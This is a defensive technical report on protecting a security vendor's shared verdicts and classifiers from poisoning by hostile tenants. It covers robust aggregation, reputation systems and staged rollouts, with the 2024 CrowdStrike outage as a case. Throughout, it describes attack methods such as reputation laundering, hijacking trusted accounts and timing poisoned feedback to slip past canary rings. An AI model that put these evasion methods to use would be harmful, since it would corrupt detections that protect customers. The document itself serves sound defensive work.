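Suppose tenants have graded phishing emails that share one design. Forty honest tenants have each sent five "malicious" verdicts, and three hostile tenants have each sent 100 "harmless" ones. In a harder case, only two honest tenants have seen the design. The table shows the shared verdict under different rules.

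| Rule | 40 honest tenants, 3 hostile | 2 honest tenants, 3 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Count every verdict | Harmless, 300 of 500 | Harmless, 300 of 310 |
| One vote per tenant | Malicious, 40 of 43 | Harmless, 3 of 5 |
| Median of the tenants' scores | Malicious | Harmless |
| Weight by reputation, hostile tenants are new | Malicious | Malicious |
| Weight by reputation, hostile tenants are hijacked old customers | Malicious | Harmless |
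| At least five tenants must agree | Malicious | No decision |
| The vendor's expert checks the link | Malicious | Malicious |

### Influence caps

A simple influence cap sets a maximum number of verdicts that count from each tenant on one question:

tenant's weight = its number of verdicts or the cap, whichever is smaller

Without a cap, the hostile tenants supply 60% of the verdicts and outvote the others. A cap of ten verdicts per tenant reduces their share to 13% (30 of 230), and one vote per tenant reduces it to 7% (3 of 43). The vendor can apply the same method to a shared classifier by reducing the weights of each tenant's training examples until they add up to no more than the cap.

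The cap has to apply to each kind of alert separately. In the largest regional pool that Freitas and Gharib describe, 300 false verdicts would be only 0.2% of the total, so a cap of 1% of the whole pool would not stop them. Microsoft's limit of 1,000 incidents per grade does not replace a separate cap for each kind of alert.

The drawback is that a tenant that has carefully checked 100 emails counts no more than one that glanced at a single email. A vendor could compromise by weighting each tenant by the square root of its number of verdicts, which would give the hostile tenants 25% of the total weight.

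Caps fail when an attacker controls enough tenants. Outvoting 40 honest tenants takes 41 hostile ones. Creating that many Sybil accounts would be expensive, but the stolen ConnectWise credential gave access to at least 162 tenants. For a rare email design, three hostile tenants can be enough.

### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

Besides capping how often a tenant counts, a vendor can use robust averaging to limit the effect of extreme values. Robust averaging matters when tenants supply numbers, such as risk scores, or when the vendor combines small models trained on each tenant's grades. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one extreme submission can decide the result of any weighted average.

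The median and the trimmed mean avoid this by ignoring the extremes. If a tenant's score is the share of its verdicts that are "harmless", the example has forty scores of 0 and three of 1. The plain mean is 0.07. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the vendor drops the three highest and three lowest scores. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the error that attackers cause in the trimmed mean grows with their share of the participants and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per participant. Four times as many graded alerts per tenant would therefore halve that error.

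Krum compares whole lists of numbers, such as model updates, and keeps the one with the smallest total squared distance from its nearest neighbours. It counts n − f − 2 neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the operator wants to withstand. Blanchard and colleagues showed that attackers working together can defeat a rule that counts the distance to every other submission. Suppose forty honest participants submit 0 and two attackers submit 1,000. A third attacker can submit about 47.6, the average of all 43 submissions, which has the smallest total squared distance from the rest. With f set to 3, Krum counts only the 38 nearest neighbours. Every honest submission has at least 38 others at distance zero, so Krum keeps an honest one.

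Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of participants. The guarantee holds with three attackers among 43 participants, because 8 is less than 43, but fails with three among five. No other rule would be robust in that second case either, because *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule is robust unless the attackers are a minority. A vendor that wants to withstand three hostile tenants therefore needs verdicts from at least seven tenants in total. With fewer, the system should abstain or ask an expert.

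Seven is a bare minimum. Bareilles and colleagues compare a rule's worst squared error with the variance among honest participants, and prove that the ratio is always at least:

f ÷ (n − 2f)

For three attackers among 43 customers, this comes to 0.08, so the worst error is at least 0.28 standard deviations. For three among seven, it comes to 3, and the worst error is at least 1.7 standard deviations. An attacker can move the result further when the honest customers differ more from one another.

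Robust averaging also discards information from honest customers. Krum uses only one submission out of 43, so many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-placed submissions. Bareilles and colleagues prove bounds that put Krum's worst error in the example between 1.05 and 2.5 standard deviations. When MultiKrum averages 40 submissions, the range is 0.57 to 1.5.

The median is especially vulnerable when honest tenants disagree, as they often do about benign positives. Suppose 21 tenants give an address a score of 0 and 21 give it 1. One more tenant can decide whether the median is 0 or 1, but would move the mean by only about 0.01. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that neither the mean nor the median strictly limits one voter's influence. *Solidago* (2022) describes scoring methods that do, for Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare online videos. A contributor's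 maximum influence is proportional to its voting right, so halving a suspicious tenant's voting right would halve the damage it could do.

Robust averaging relies on honest contributions being alike and hostile ones standing out. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest participant draws on the same kind of data, but a bank's data differ from a university's. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker can keep its updates within the normal range, and the attacks on these rules described earlier did so.

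### Weighting tenants by their record

Reputation weighting gives more weight to verdicts from tenants whose earlier verdicts proved accurate. If established tenants have a weight of 0.9 and new ones 0.1, two honest established tenants, with a combined weight of 1.8, outvote three hostile new ones, with 0.3. Reputation weighting can therefore give the right result in a case that a cap alone gets wrong.

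The anti-spam company Cloudmark patented an early version. Prakash (2008), in *Method and apparatus to block spam based on spam reports*, describes how it works:

1. A user reports an email as spam. The mail program sends the server a signature, a short code calculated from the email's content, and proof of the user's identity.
2. The server looks up the user's trust factor, which depends on how often other users agreed with that person's earlier reports.
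3. The server combines the trust factors of everyone who reported the email into a confidence rating.
4. If the rating passes a threshold, the server adds the signature to a spam database, and other users' mail programs can divert matching emails.
5. If enough users later report that the email is not spam, the server may remove it.

A patent describes a design, which may differ from the product. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) confirms that Cloudmark's commercial system used reporters' trustworthiness but notes that many details were unpublished. The patent also defines accuracy circularly, since a report counts as accurate when others agree with it. A tenant that correctly reports a new attack before others recognise it could therefore lose trust.

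Zheleva and colleagues designed and tested their own system, in which trust is slow to gain and quick to lose:

trust after a correct report = trust + α × (1 − trust)

trust after a wrong report = trust − β × trust

A user can gain trust only once in each period, such as a day, but loses it for every wrong report. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, a new account that reports correctly every day needs 22 days to reach a trust of 0.9. One wrong report then cuts its trust to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 days to get back to 0.9.

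In a simulation of 1,000 users, 15% were malicious and sent half of the reports. Strict settings kept the malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of the honest ones. Lenient settings admitted all the honest users, but 14% of the group was malicious. Attackers who always reported correctly could get in even under the strict settings, so the admission rule only delays patient attackers.

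The method is still attractive. In tests on real reports to a large email provider, about 35,000 trusted users, fewer than 1% of accounts, reported 44% of the spam campaigns that had passed the existing filter. For more than a third of campaigns, they reported at least a day earlier on average than other users.

An attacker can also mix true and false reports to keep a useful reputation. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, call this reputation laundering. They studied language-model agents that compete in simulated markets and can report one another for breaking rules. A small model checks reports, and each reporter has a reputation:

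reputation = (2 + correct reports) ÷ (3 + correct reports + penalties)

In the simplest version, each false report adds one to the penalties. A tougher version adds a larger fixed number, such as three. An escalating version adds three for the first false report, six for the second, nine for the third, and so on. The table applies these formulas to three records.

| Record | One per false report | Three per false report | Escalating |
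|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, 50 false | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 19 correct, 1 false | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 950 correct, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Escalation removes the launderer's influence, and this version came first or second in 11 of Ye and Steinhardt's 12 tests. But the customers in the last two rows are equally accurate, and the larger contributor loses most of its reputation just because it has graded more alerts. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much, but a security vendor would have to let old mistakes expire.

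Harsh penalties also deter honest reporting. Ye and Steinhardt tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the reporting system, but in one test it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents sometimes made mistakes.

Reputation weighting gives no protection if an attacker hijacks established customers. If all five tenants in the example had a weight of 0.9, the three hostile ones would outvote the two honest ones by 2.7 to 1.8. A vendor could limit the extra weight a tenant gets for a good record. It could also hold back verdicts from a tenant whose behaviour suddenly changes, such as one that normally grades five emails of a kind and now grades 100.

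### The influence limiter

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarise the influence limiter, a more exact rule that they introduced in 2007. It requires each rater to earn the power to do harm by first doing some good.

The operator chooses n, the number of fake identities it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will accept from them. Each rater starts with an allowance of c ÷ n. The software records how much each rating changes a prediction. Once the true answer is known, the rater gains credit if the rating moved the prediction closer to that answer and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away. The software limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the rater can never lose more than its credit plus the allowance.

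If each new tenant has a damage allowance of c/n, an attacker with up to n fake identities can do at most c damage in total, even if there are few honest raters. Suppose one unit of damage moves one score all the way from right to wrong, and a vendor accepts a total of one unit from 100 fake tenants. Each new tenant then has an allowance of 0.01. Three hostile tenants could do about 0.03 units of damage between them, whether they sent three verdicts or 300.

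The limiter also makes a good record harder to fake. On PhishTank, a user who always voted "phishing" looked accurate. Under the limiter, a vote that agrees with an already correct prediction doesn't change that prediction, so it doesn't improve the voter's record.

This protection also means that honest newcomers' first ratings barely count. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n ÷ c. If c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 doubles this limit. They also prove that any rule with the same guarantee must lose a similar amount in the worst case, because it can't distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser until they have rated many items. A system that could withstand unlimited fake identities would therefore have to ignore all ratings.

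The guarantee has gaps that matter for security. A recommender system can check a prediction against the target user's later rating, but a security vendor may never learn whether an analyst was right to close an alert. The limiter counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not its effect on later ones. It also treats all errors as equal, so an attacker could earn credit by correctly grading hundreds of nuisance emails and then use it all on one campaign that steals passwords. Someone who hijacks an old account can also use the credit its owner earned.

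### Agreement between independent tenants

A vendor can instead require a minimum number of tenants to agree before the system acts. If at most three tenants are hostile, any verdict that four support has at least one honest supporter, although that supporter might be mistaken. With a minimum of five, the forty "malicious" votes in the example pass and the three "harmless" votes do not. If only two honest tenants have seen the email, neither side reaches five and the system abstains. EmilyAI's minimum, described earlier, works this way.

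Agreement among tenants means little unless they are independent. A vendor could count tenants as one if they share an owner, a managed provider or the credential used to submit their verdicts. It could also give less weight to verdicts from analysts who had already seen the copilot's suggestion.

CrowdSec applies corroboration on a large scale. Its free software watches for attacks on more than 300,000 servers and reports the attackers' internet addresses. CrowdSec currently puts an address on its shared list only after several checks:

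- Only installations with at least six months of accurate reports count.
- At least 50 of them must report the address, and more for some types of attack.
- The reports must come from many different networks.
- CrowdSec keeps all, half, a quarter or none of the reports from a detection rule, depending on how certain it is that the rule identifies real attacks.
- A reporter loses trust if other users have reported the reporter's own address.

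CrowdSec users gain trust by showing commitment, for instance by running the software for a long time or proving that they own well-known public servers. CrowdSec wants poisoning to be expensive, and running real equipment for a long time costs money.

According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist* documentation, the company also ignores reports from detection rules that a user has written or edited. Each installation sends a code calculated from the rule, and CrowdSec compares it with the code for the official version. But users may change the software that reads their servers' logs, so an attacker could presumably feed invented events to an official rule. The waiting period and the minimum of 50 would then be the main obstacles.

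CrowdSec advertises "zero false positives". Its rules should make false positives rare, but they also exclude most real attackers. According to CrowdSec, most attack one or two machines and then vanish, so they never qualify for the shared list. A smaller vendor could not copy CrowdSec's threshold. In the example, a minimum of 50 would stop even the forty honest tenants from warning anyone, while a minimum of five would be much easier for an attacker to meet. Zheleva and colleagues found a similar trade-off when their system needed more than one report, as their trusted users then caught far less spam.

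### Checks against trusted answers

An expert can settle a question that voting can't. In the harder case, one of the vendor's analysts could open the link, find a fake login page and overrule all three hostile tenants. The vendor would also learn that those tenants had sent 300 false verdicts.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to model training. The server has a small, trustworthy dataset of its own and groups participants by how well their models perform on it. Because this evidence doesn't come from the participants, the method needs only one of them to be honest, rather than a majority. It also works when the number of hostile participants is unknown. In tests on standard image collections, it did better than the trimmed mean, median and Krum against several attacks, including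 false labels.

CrowdSec gets its trusted answers from honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to attract attackers. At first it distributed only addresses that its own honeypots had caught, and it added users' reports once it had a reputation system. It now compares users' reports with the honeypots' data. If a user reports an address and a honeypot later detects the same kind of attack from it, the user is probably running a real server and reporting honestly.

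Checking verdicts requires mainly expert time, and random checks use that time poorly. In the earlier example of an intruder who adds 50 false verdicts to a customer's 5,000, an expert who checks 20 at random has only an 18% chance of finding a false one. Checking the verdicts that are about to change a shared result would be more efficient, especially when few customers have seen the item.

These checks also fail where the vendor has no trustworthy answer, as with a brand-new technique or a supposed penetration test.

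### Stricter rules for "harmless" verdicts

A vendor can demand stronger evidence for "harmless" than for "malicious", because customers are less likely to notice a wrongly closed alert. A simple rule is to close an alert automatically only if:

chance of a real attack × cost of missing it < cost of a review

If missing an attack costs 1,000 times as much as reviewing an alert, suppressing an alert is worthwhile only when the chance that it's an attack is below 0.1%. Customers' votes alone can rarely establish that. Even if all 43 customers found a type of alert harmless, it could plausibly still be an attack at up to 7% of companies.

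Zheleva and colleagues went furthest in this direction. In their system, "not spam" reports cannot clear a message and can only lower the reporter's trust, if the community has judged the message to be spam. A spammer who earned trust could stop reporting spam but couldn't get any spam through. This restriction had little downside, because the provider received about 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, compared with 1.5 million spam reports. Cloudmark's patent, by contrast, allows "not spam" reports to remove an entry.

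A security copilot would lose more by ignoring "harmless" verdicts. Most of the incidents that Microsoft's customers graded were false or benign positives, and much of the product's value lies in sparing analysts the work of reviewing them. One compromise is to let pooled "harmless" verdicts lower an alert's priority but allow only the customer's own analysts or the vendor's experts to close it. Customers would still have to review many harmless alerts.

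Making "malicious" verdicts easier to accept also makes it easier to cause false positives. CrowdSec guards against this by excluding addresses that many people depend on, such as those of the servers that look up website names. VirusTotal's collection of clean files protected well-known programs in a similar way. The response can also be milder when the evidence is weaker. For example, two "malicious" verdicts might justify holding an email for review at other customers, but not deleting it from every mailbox.

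### Honest customers who look like poisoners

Now suppose the three tenants that sent "harmless" verdicts are honest. They bought phishing training from the same supplier, whose simulated emails copy the criminals' design, and their analysts correctly marked those emails as harmless. The vendor sees the same 300 verdicts as before. No counting rule can distinguish these tenants from poisoners, because the two cases differ only in facts about the tenants, which the verdicts don't contain.

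The shared verdict should still be "malicious", since the email is an attack everywhere else. But the three customers should be able to overrule it for themselves, and should not lose reputation for a verdict that was right at their own company. A vendor can avoid most of this harm by adjusting reputations only for verdicts it can check independently, such as those about malware or fake login pages.

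Experiments with federated learning suggest that the harm to honest minorities can be severe. *FUSE* (2026) tested several screening methods. One, which screens updates by size, rejected 61% to 69% of hostile submissions, but also 22% to 36% of submissions from the honest participants whom the shared model served worst. Under the most damaging attack, it rejected almost 92% of those honest submissions. The paper's own method rejected at least 86% of hostile submissions and at most 10% of the honest ones from that group, so better screening can reduce the problem.

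The problem also arises with security data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) combined participants' updates by taking medians and added noise to protect privacy. It calls for new methods to separate noisy minority contributions from hostile outliers, and says more varied real traffic will probably make the problem worse.

Some systems exclude a fixed share of participants. *SeCTIS* (2024), a framework for sharing threat intelligence between organisations, uses only contributions from the 70% of participants with the highest reputations. This reduced errors in tests where 10% to 30% of participants were hostile. If only three of 43 tenants were hostile, it would still exclude 13, including at least ten honest ones. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that wrongly accused participants may lose their reputation or rewards and stop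 contributing. That would leave the pool with even less information about unusual companies.

Human review before any penalty can keep such mistakes rare. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulated a system with several automatic screens. Together, the screens flagged 15% of honest accounts, but only 5.1% lost enough standing to need human review. Assuming reviewers clear nine in ten of the honest accounts they review, the system would wrongly punish about 0.5% of all honest accounts. For a vendor with 5,000 honest tenants, these rates would mean about 255 reviews and 25 wrongful penalties.

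Another possibility is to give different groups of customers different answers. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. A security vendor could similarly pool hospitals' verdicts separately from software companies' verdicts. Smaller pools would suit their members better, but an attacker would need fewer tenants to take one over.

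### Records that make removal possible

Any of these defences can fail, so a vendor must also be able to remove a tenant's contribution afterwards. To do that, it must record each verdict's tenant, its time, and the shared results that used it. Once the vendor identifies the three hostile tenants, it can recount the votes without them and get 40 to 0.

Removing verdicts from a trained model takes longer than a recount, because the vendor has to retrain the model without them. CrowdSec says it can replay past data through different versions of its rules after a poisoning attempt. It also tests new rules in a "shadow mode", where staff can compare the new decisions with the current ones before the rules affect anyone.

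Recounting the votes does not restore lost reputation. If the three hostile tenants had won the harder case, the two honest tenants might have lost reputation for disagreeing with the result. Zheleva and colleagues describe this problem in their system, where a false spam verdict also reduces trust in users who later report the message correctly. The vendor would therefore need to recalculate every tenant's reputation from the date of the first false verdict. It would also need to know which suggestions analysts saw, because some honest analysts may have accepted poisoned ones.

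Records of which tenant sent each verdict conflict with some privacy measures. A vendor that strips tenants' names from verdicts before pooling them can't later find the verdicts a hostile tenant sent. It could instead replace the names with codes and let only a few employees see which tenant each code represents, but the codes would still be sensitive information.

Removal starts only after somebody notices the poisoning, and it can't recover passwords already stolen. A staged rollout, in which a changed result first reaches only a few tenants, would give the vendor some time to notice.

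## Releasing shared detections safely: the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's own staff wrote the update and released it "as part of regular operations". Neither an attack nor customers' feedback caused the outage, so it is a precedent only for the last step of cross-customer contamination, in which a vendor sends one faulty item to everyone. CrowdStrike has published a detailed account of the failure and has since changed how it releases detection content (the rules, signatures and configuration that its product uses to recognise threats).

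### How the update failed

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which lists patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for, skipped these stages. A CrowdStrike executive told the US Congress that the company sends out 10 to 12 such updates a day, according to CRN's *‘More Oversight’ Now In Place To Prevent Repeat Of Massive IT Outage*.

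The trouble began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to several mistakes that combined:

1. The definition of the new detection type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
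2. In every test, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The first four detections of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there.
3. A program called the Content Validator checked each update before release, but it relied on the same definition and also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
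4. CrowdStrike released the update without trying it on a small group of customers first.

One of the two detections released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so the sensor looked for a 21st value and read memory beyond the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline for that whole period were not affected. According to TechTarget, Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to Channel Dive. Withdrawing the update stopped the spread but did not repair computers that could no longer start. Ten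 days later, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online.

The validator's failure is the closest parallel to contamination. It could not detect the error because it relied on the faulty definition, just as a test set graded by customers cannot reveal grading errors those customers share. The four uneventful releases worked only because nothing in them depended on the missing value. A model with a learned blind spot would likewise seem to work until a matching attack arrived.

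### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every field with a specific pattern and running further tests on each new detection before release. These repairs address the error CrowdStrike found, and its changes to the release process should also limit the damage from unforeseen errors.

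CrowdStrike now sends each new detection first to a small set of computers, called a canary group. If nothing goes wrong, it releases the detection to successively larger groups, called deployment rings. After each release, the company waits and collects data on crashes, performance problems and sudden rises in false positives. If it finds a problem, it rolls the change back to the previous version. If the July 2024 update had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

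Customers also gained control over when content arrives. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical equipment. Customers can also pin content to keep their computers on a chosen version. The sensor can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch it to safe mode, a basic state in which recovery is easier.

CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, a technical reference for administrators, lists the available settings. Customers can take content early, take it at general release or, for most categories, pause it. Those who wait for general release can add a delay of up to 72 hours. One category covers lists of items to allow or block, the kind of content a false verdict could corrupt. CrowdStrike doesn't say there whether customers' verdicts contribute to those lists.

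### What Microsoft asks of security vendors

The Microsoft Virus Initiative is Microsoft's programme for companies whose security products run on Windows. Members must now release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the effects and test their procedures for handling incidents, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CrowdStrike said in the same announcement that it had met all the new standards. Microsoft vice president David Weston said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a vendor that can't meet the requirements can't be a partner.

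An ESET executive told Channel Dive in March 2026 that about 100 companies belong to the programme. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict its rules are, because Microsoft's published membership criteria don't specify how large the first ring must be or how long a vendor must wait, and members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The rules also cover only "updates to Windows endpoints", meaning the computers that run the security product. A shared model that runs in the vendor's cloud, as a copilot's usually does, seems to fall outside them, as does a change to a shared reputation score. Guidance from American agencies and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) is broader and recommends that all code and configuration changes pass through defined phases. A vendor could still argue that a retrained model or a new verdict is neither code nor configuration. CrowdStrike made a similar distinction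 between code and content before the outage.

Microsoft is also moving security products out of the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* announced in November 2026 that a platform for this was generally available, and CrowdStrike plans to support it in early 2027. The move should make crashes like the one in 2024 less damaging, but it won't prevent wrong verdicts, because a product outside the kernel can still block a harmless file or miss a malicious one.

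### Faulty releases that resembled a wrong verdict

The CrowdStrike update crashed computers before it could classify anything as safe or malicious. In other faulty releases, the product kept running but treated something harmless as a threat, which is closer to what a poisoned verdict does.

On 21 April 2010 McAfee released a signature file that identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. The product quarantined the file on computers running one version of Windows XP, and many of them restarted endlessly. McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010), and estimated that the error affected less than 0.5% of its customers. It released a corrected file later that day. Many companies used a central tool to distribute McAfee's updates, which made the bad file spread faster. The tool could not repair the affected computers because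 they had lost their network connection, as DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains.

On 13 January 2023, a faulty Microsoft Defender rule deleted shortcuts from customers' Start menus and taskbars. The rule was meant to stop Office macros, which are small programs inside documents, from calling certain Windows functions. Woodgate (2023) warned in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the corrected update did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft supplied a script that recreated many of them, and ten days later the script had reached version 5.0. Customers who ran the rule in audit mode, which records what a rule would have done without acting, lost no shortcuts.

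Machine-learning models have made similar mistakes. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that for about 50 hours in April 2025, a model in Microsoft's email service marked genuine Adobe emails as spam because they resembled spam. The day after that error ended, users noticed that the service was treating emails from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* recounts that Microsoft reported on 1 May that it had reverted to an earlier version of the model. In September 2026, Defender blocked links to Google search results in emails and Teams messages for about seven and a half hours. Microsoft then began reviewing how it rates the reputation of web addresses, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*.

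None of these accounts attributes the errors to an attacker or to customers' verdicts. They show that correcting a shared verdict can take from hours to days, even when the error affects something as familiar as Gmail or Google, and that damage may remain after the correction.

### What a first ring would notice

Staged rollout is good at catching obvious faults. A crash shows up within minutes because computers stop reporting to the vendor. A flood of false positives also shows up quickly in the number of alerts, though customers may take longer to complain about a model that sends some genuine emails to a junk folder. But staging doesn't catch every obvious fault. Microsoft releases Defender updates gradually, yet WinFuture's *Windows Defender* (2026) describes an August update, meant to close a security hole, that crashed virus scans for users around the world.

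A learned blind spot produces no crash, alert or complaint. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a shared classifier so that it lets through phishing emails of one design. The vendor releases the new model to 50 of its 5,000 tenants and watches for a day. The computers run normally and alerts fall slightly, which looks like an improvement, so the vendor releases the model to the next ring of tenants.

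The first ring might not receive the emails in question. If 20 randomly chosen tenants out of 5,000 received them that day, the chance that at least one belonged to a ring of 50 would be only about 18%. An attacker can reduce that chance to almost nothing by waiting until the rollout is complete to send them. An attacker with their own tenant could send test emails to it to find out when the poisoned model arrives. Release notes and dashboards, which help honest customers follow an update, would make this easier.

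Rings also work best when the fault depends on something that varies between customers. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Weston has said that they guard against false assumptions about location and hardware. But if every tenant uses the same poisoned model, the first ring has the same blind spot as the last, and waiting longer helps only if somebody is looking for it. For example, none of OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o had targeted excessive friendliness, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

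### Replaying known attacks

One way to look for a blind spot is to keep a library of past attacks and run every new model on it before release. This is useful even without an attacker, because a malware detector that trains only on new samples can lose the ability to recognise old ones. *MADAR* (2025) describes this problem and uses the term "retrograde malware attack" for cases where criminals exploit it by bringing back malware that the detector no longer recognises, perhaps slightly modified.

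The vendor should report the results separately for each kind of attack. Suppose the library holds 10,000 attacks, of which 20 use the technique that a poisoner wants to hide. If the old model caught all 20 and the new model misses them all, the detection rate for that technique falls from 100% to zero, but the overall rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which few people would question.

The vendor should take the library's labels from its own laboratory and investigators, not from customers' grades. Even a perfect library contains only known attacks, so a test against it would miss a poisoner who plans to use a new technique.

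### Comparing the old and new models

A vendor can also run both models on the same alerts and examine where they differ. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term security regression for malware that a detector caught before an update and misses afterwards. It builds on a more general measure:

negative flip = an item that the old model labelled correctly and the new model labels wrongly

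An overall score can hide negative flips. The table gives invented results for 1,000 real attacks.

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model caught | 935 | 15 |
| Old model missed | 20 | 30 |

The new model catches 955 attacks, five more than the old one, but it misses 15 that the old one caught. Some losses are normal whenever a vendor retrains a model. If 12 of the 15 involve the same administrative tool, however, an expert should review them before release.

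The attacker's own alerts may be the best place to look for signs of poisoning. An attacker can only mark activity as harmless if it has triggered an alert, so the vendor already holds examples of what the attacker wants to hide. The old model probably rated some of these alerts malicious, and the new one rates them harmless. If the vendor scores the new model against customers' grades, those changes will count as improvements because the attacker graded the alerts harmless. The vendor therefore needs to list every change from malicious to harmless, whatever the customer's grade, and have an expert check a sample from each group of similar alerts.

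If the vendor has recorded which tenant sent each verdict, it can also retrain the model without the tenant that supplied most of the relevant verdicts and see whether the change disappears. This would show how much that tenant had influenced the result, though it would not prove bad faith.

A patient attacker could spread poisoned feedback over many model versions so that each differs only slightly from the one before. Comparing the new model with one from six months earlier, as well as with last week's, should make the drift easier to see. Comparing models doesn't help if the old model never detected the attacker's technique and the poisoned feedback only stops the new one from learning it.

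### Running the new model without letting it act

A vendor can test a new model in shadow mode, where only the old model's decisions take effect. CrowdSec tests new rules in shadow mode, and Defender's audit mode is similar for individual rules.

For blind spots, a shadow run has two advantages over a canary group. The old model still protects everyone, so the vendor can learn which attacks the new model misses without any customer suffering from those misses. The vendor can also test at every tenant at once. In the earlier example, it would see the emails at all 20 tenants that received them, not just at any in the first ring. It could then investigate each case where only the old model raised an alarm.

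The main cost of shadow runs is computing. Running a small classifier twice is cheap, but running a language-model agent twice on every alert could nearly double the bill, so a vendor might shadow only a sample of alerts, prioritizing rare ones. Like other comparisons, shadow runs produce no disagreement to investigate if the attacker stays inactive until the test ends or both models miss the attack.

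Because each of these tests can miss a blind spot, the vendor also needs a way to recover. Restoring the old model does not reopen alerts that the poisoned one closed. The vendor would have to run a clean model over the alerts closed since the release and notify any customer whose alert was real. It can do this only for alerts whose evidence it has kept.

### The cost of waiting

Every test and waiting period delays protection. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two release speeds for Defender. Software and driver updates come out monthly, after weeks of testing, and roll out in stages that start with Microsoft's own employees. New detection information can come out several times a day, which is too often for the same process. Microsoft still releases it in stages, but more quickly, and keeps it out of the kernel so that an error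 does less harm. Microsoft says it can correct problems through the cloud in minutes.

Delaying a block can leave more phishing victims unprotected. The table shows the share of victims whom a block could still protect in the last ring to receive it. It assumes that the campaign lasts 21 hours, the average in *Sunrise to Sunset*, that victims arrive at an even rate, and that the vendor confirms the attack after one hour.

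| Delay after confirmation | Victims still to come |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 4 hours | 76% |
| 8 hours | 57% |
| 24 hours | None |

These figures are only a rough guide, because real victims don't arrive evenly and customers in earlier rings get the block sooner. They suggest that a one-day delay, though reasonable for a new driver, would make a phishing block nearly useless. A customer that delays its block lists by the maximum 72 hours loses most of the benefit of other customers' warnings about such campaigns.

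"Harmless" verdicts are usually less urgent than "malicious" ones. If a vendor waits two weeks before letting a retrained model close a new type of alert, analysts spend two more weeks reviewing alerts they were already reviewing. That is a real burden in a busy SOC, but no customer loses protection. Wrong "harmless" verdicts are also the hardest contamination to notice, and delaying "harmless" verdicts does the least harm. A vendor could therefore hold back any change that makes the product ignore more, but release a "malicious" verdict about a single link within minutes, provided it can withdraw the verdict just as fast. A retrained model often adds detections and ignores more activity at the same time, so the vendor could release urgent detections in a separate list and hold the model back for its shadow run.

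Rolling back to an older version also removes the useful detections the newer one added, and Microsoft advises caution before rolling back a large group of devices. A customer that pins its content to avoid a bad update stops receiving good updates too. Vendors can reduce this loss by making each detection separately removable, as blocklist entries are.

The main exception to releasing "harmless" verdicts slowly is correcting a false positive. When McAfee's product was quarantining part of Windows, customers needed the company to declare the file safe immediately. An attacker could try to exploit that urgency by complaining from several tenants that the product was blocking an essential program. McAfee could compare the quarantined file with Microsoft's original. When the vendor doesn't know the program, a safer emergency measure would be to stop the automatic blocking but keep the alert,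 so that customers can work while somebody checks the program.

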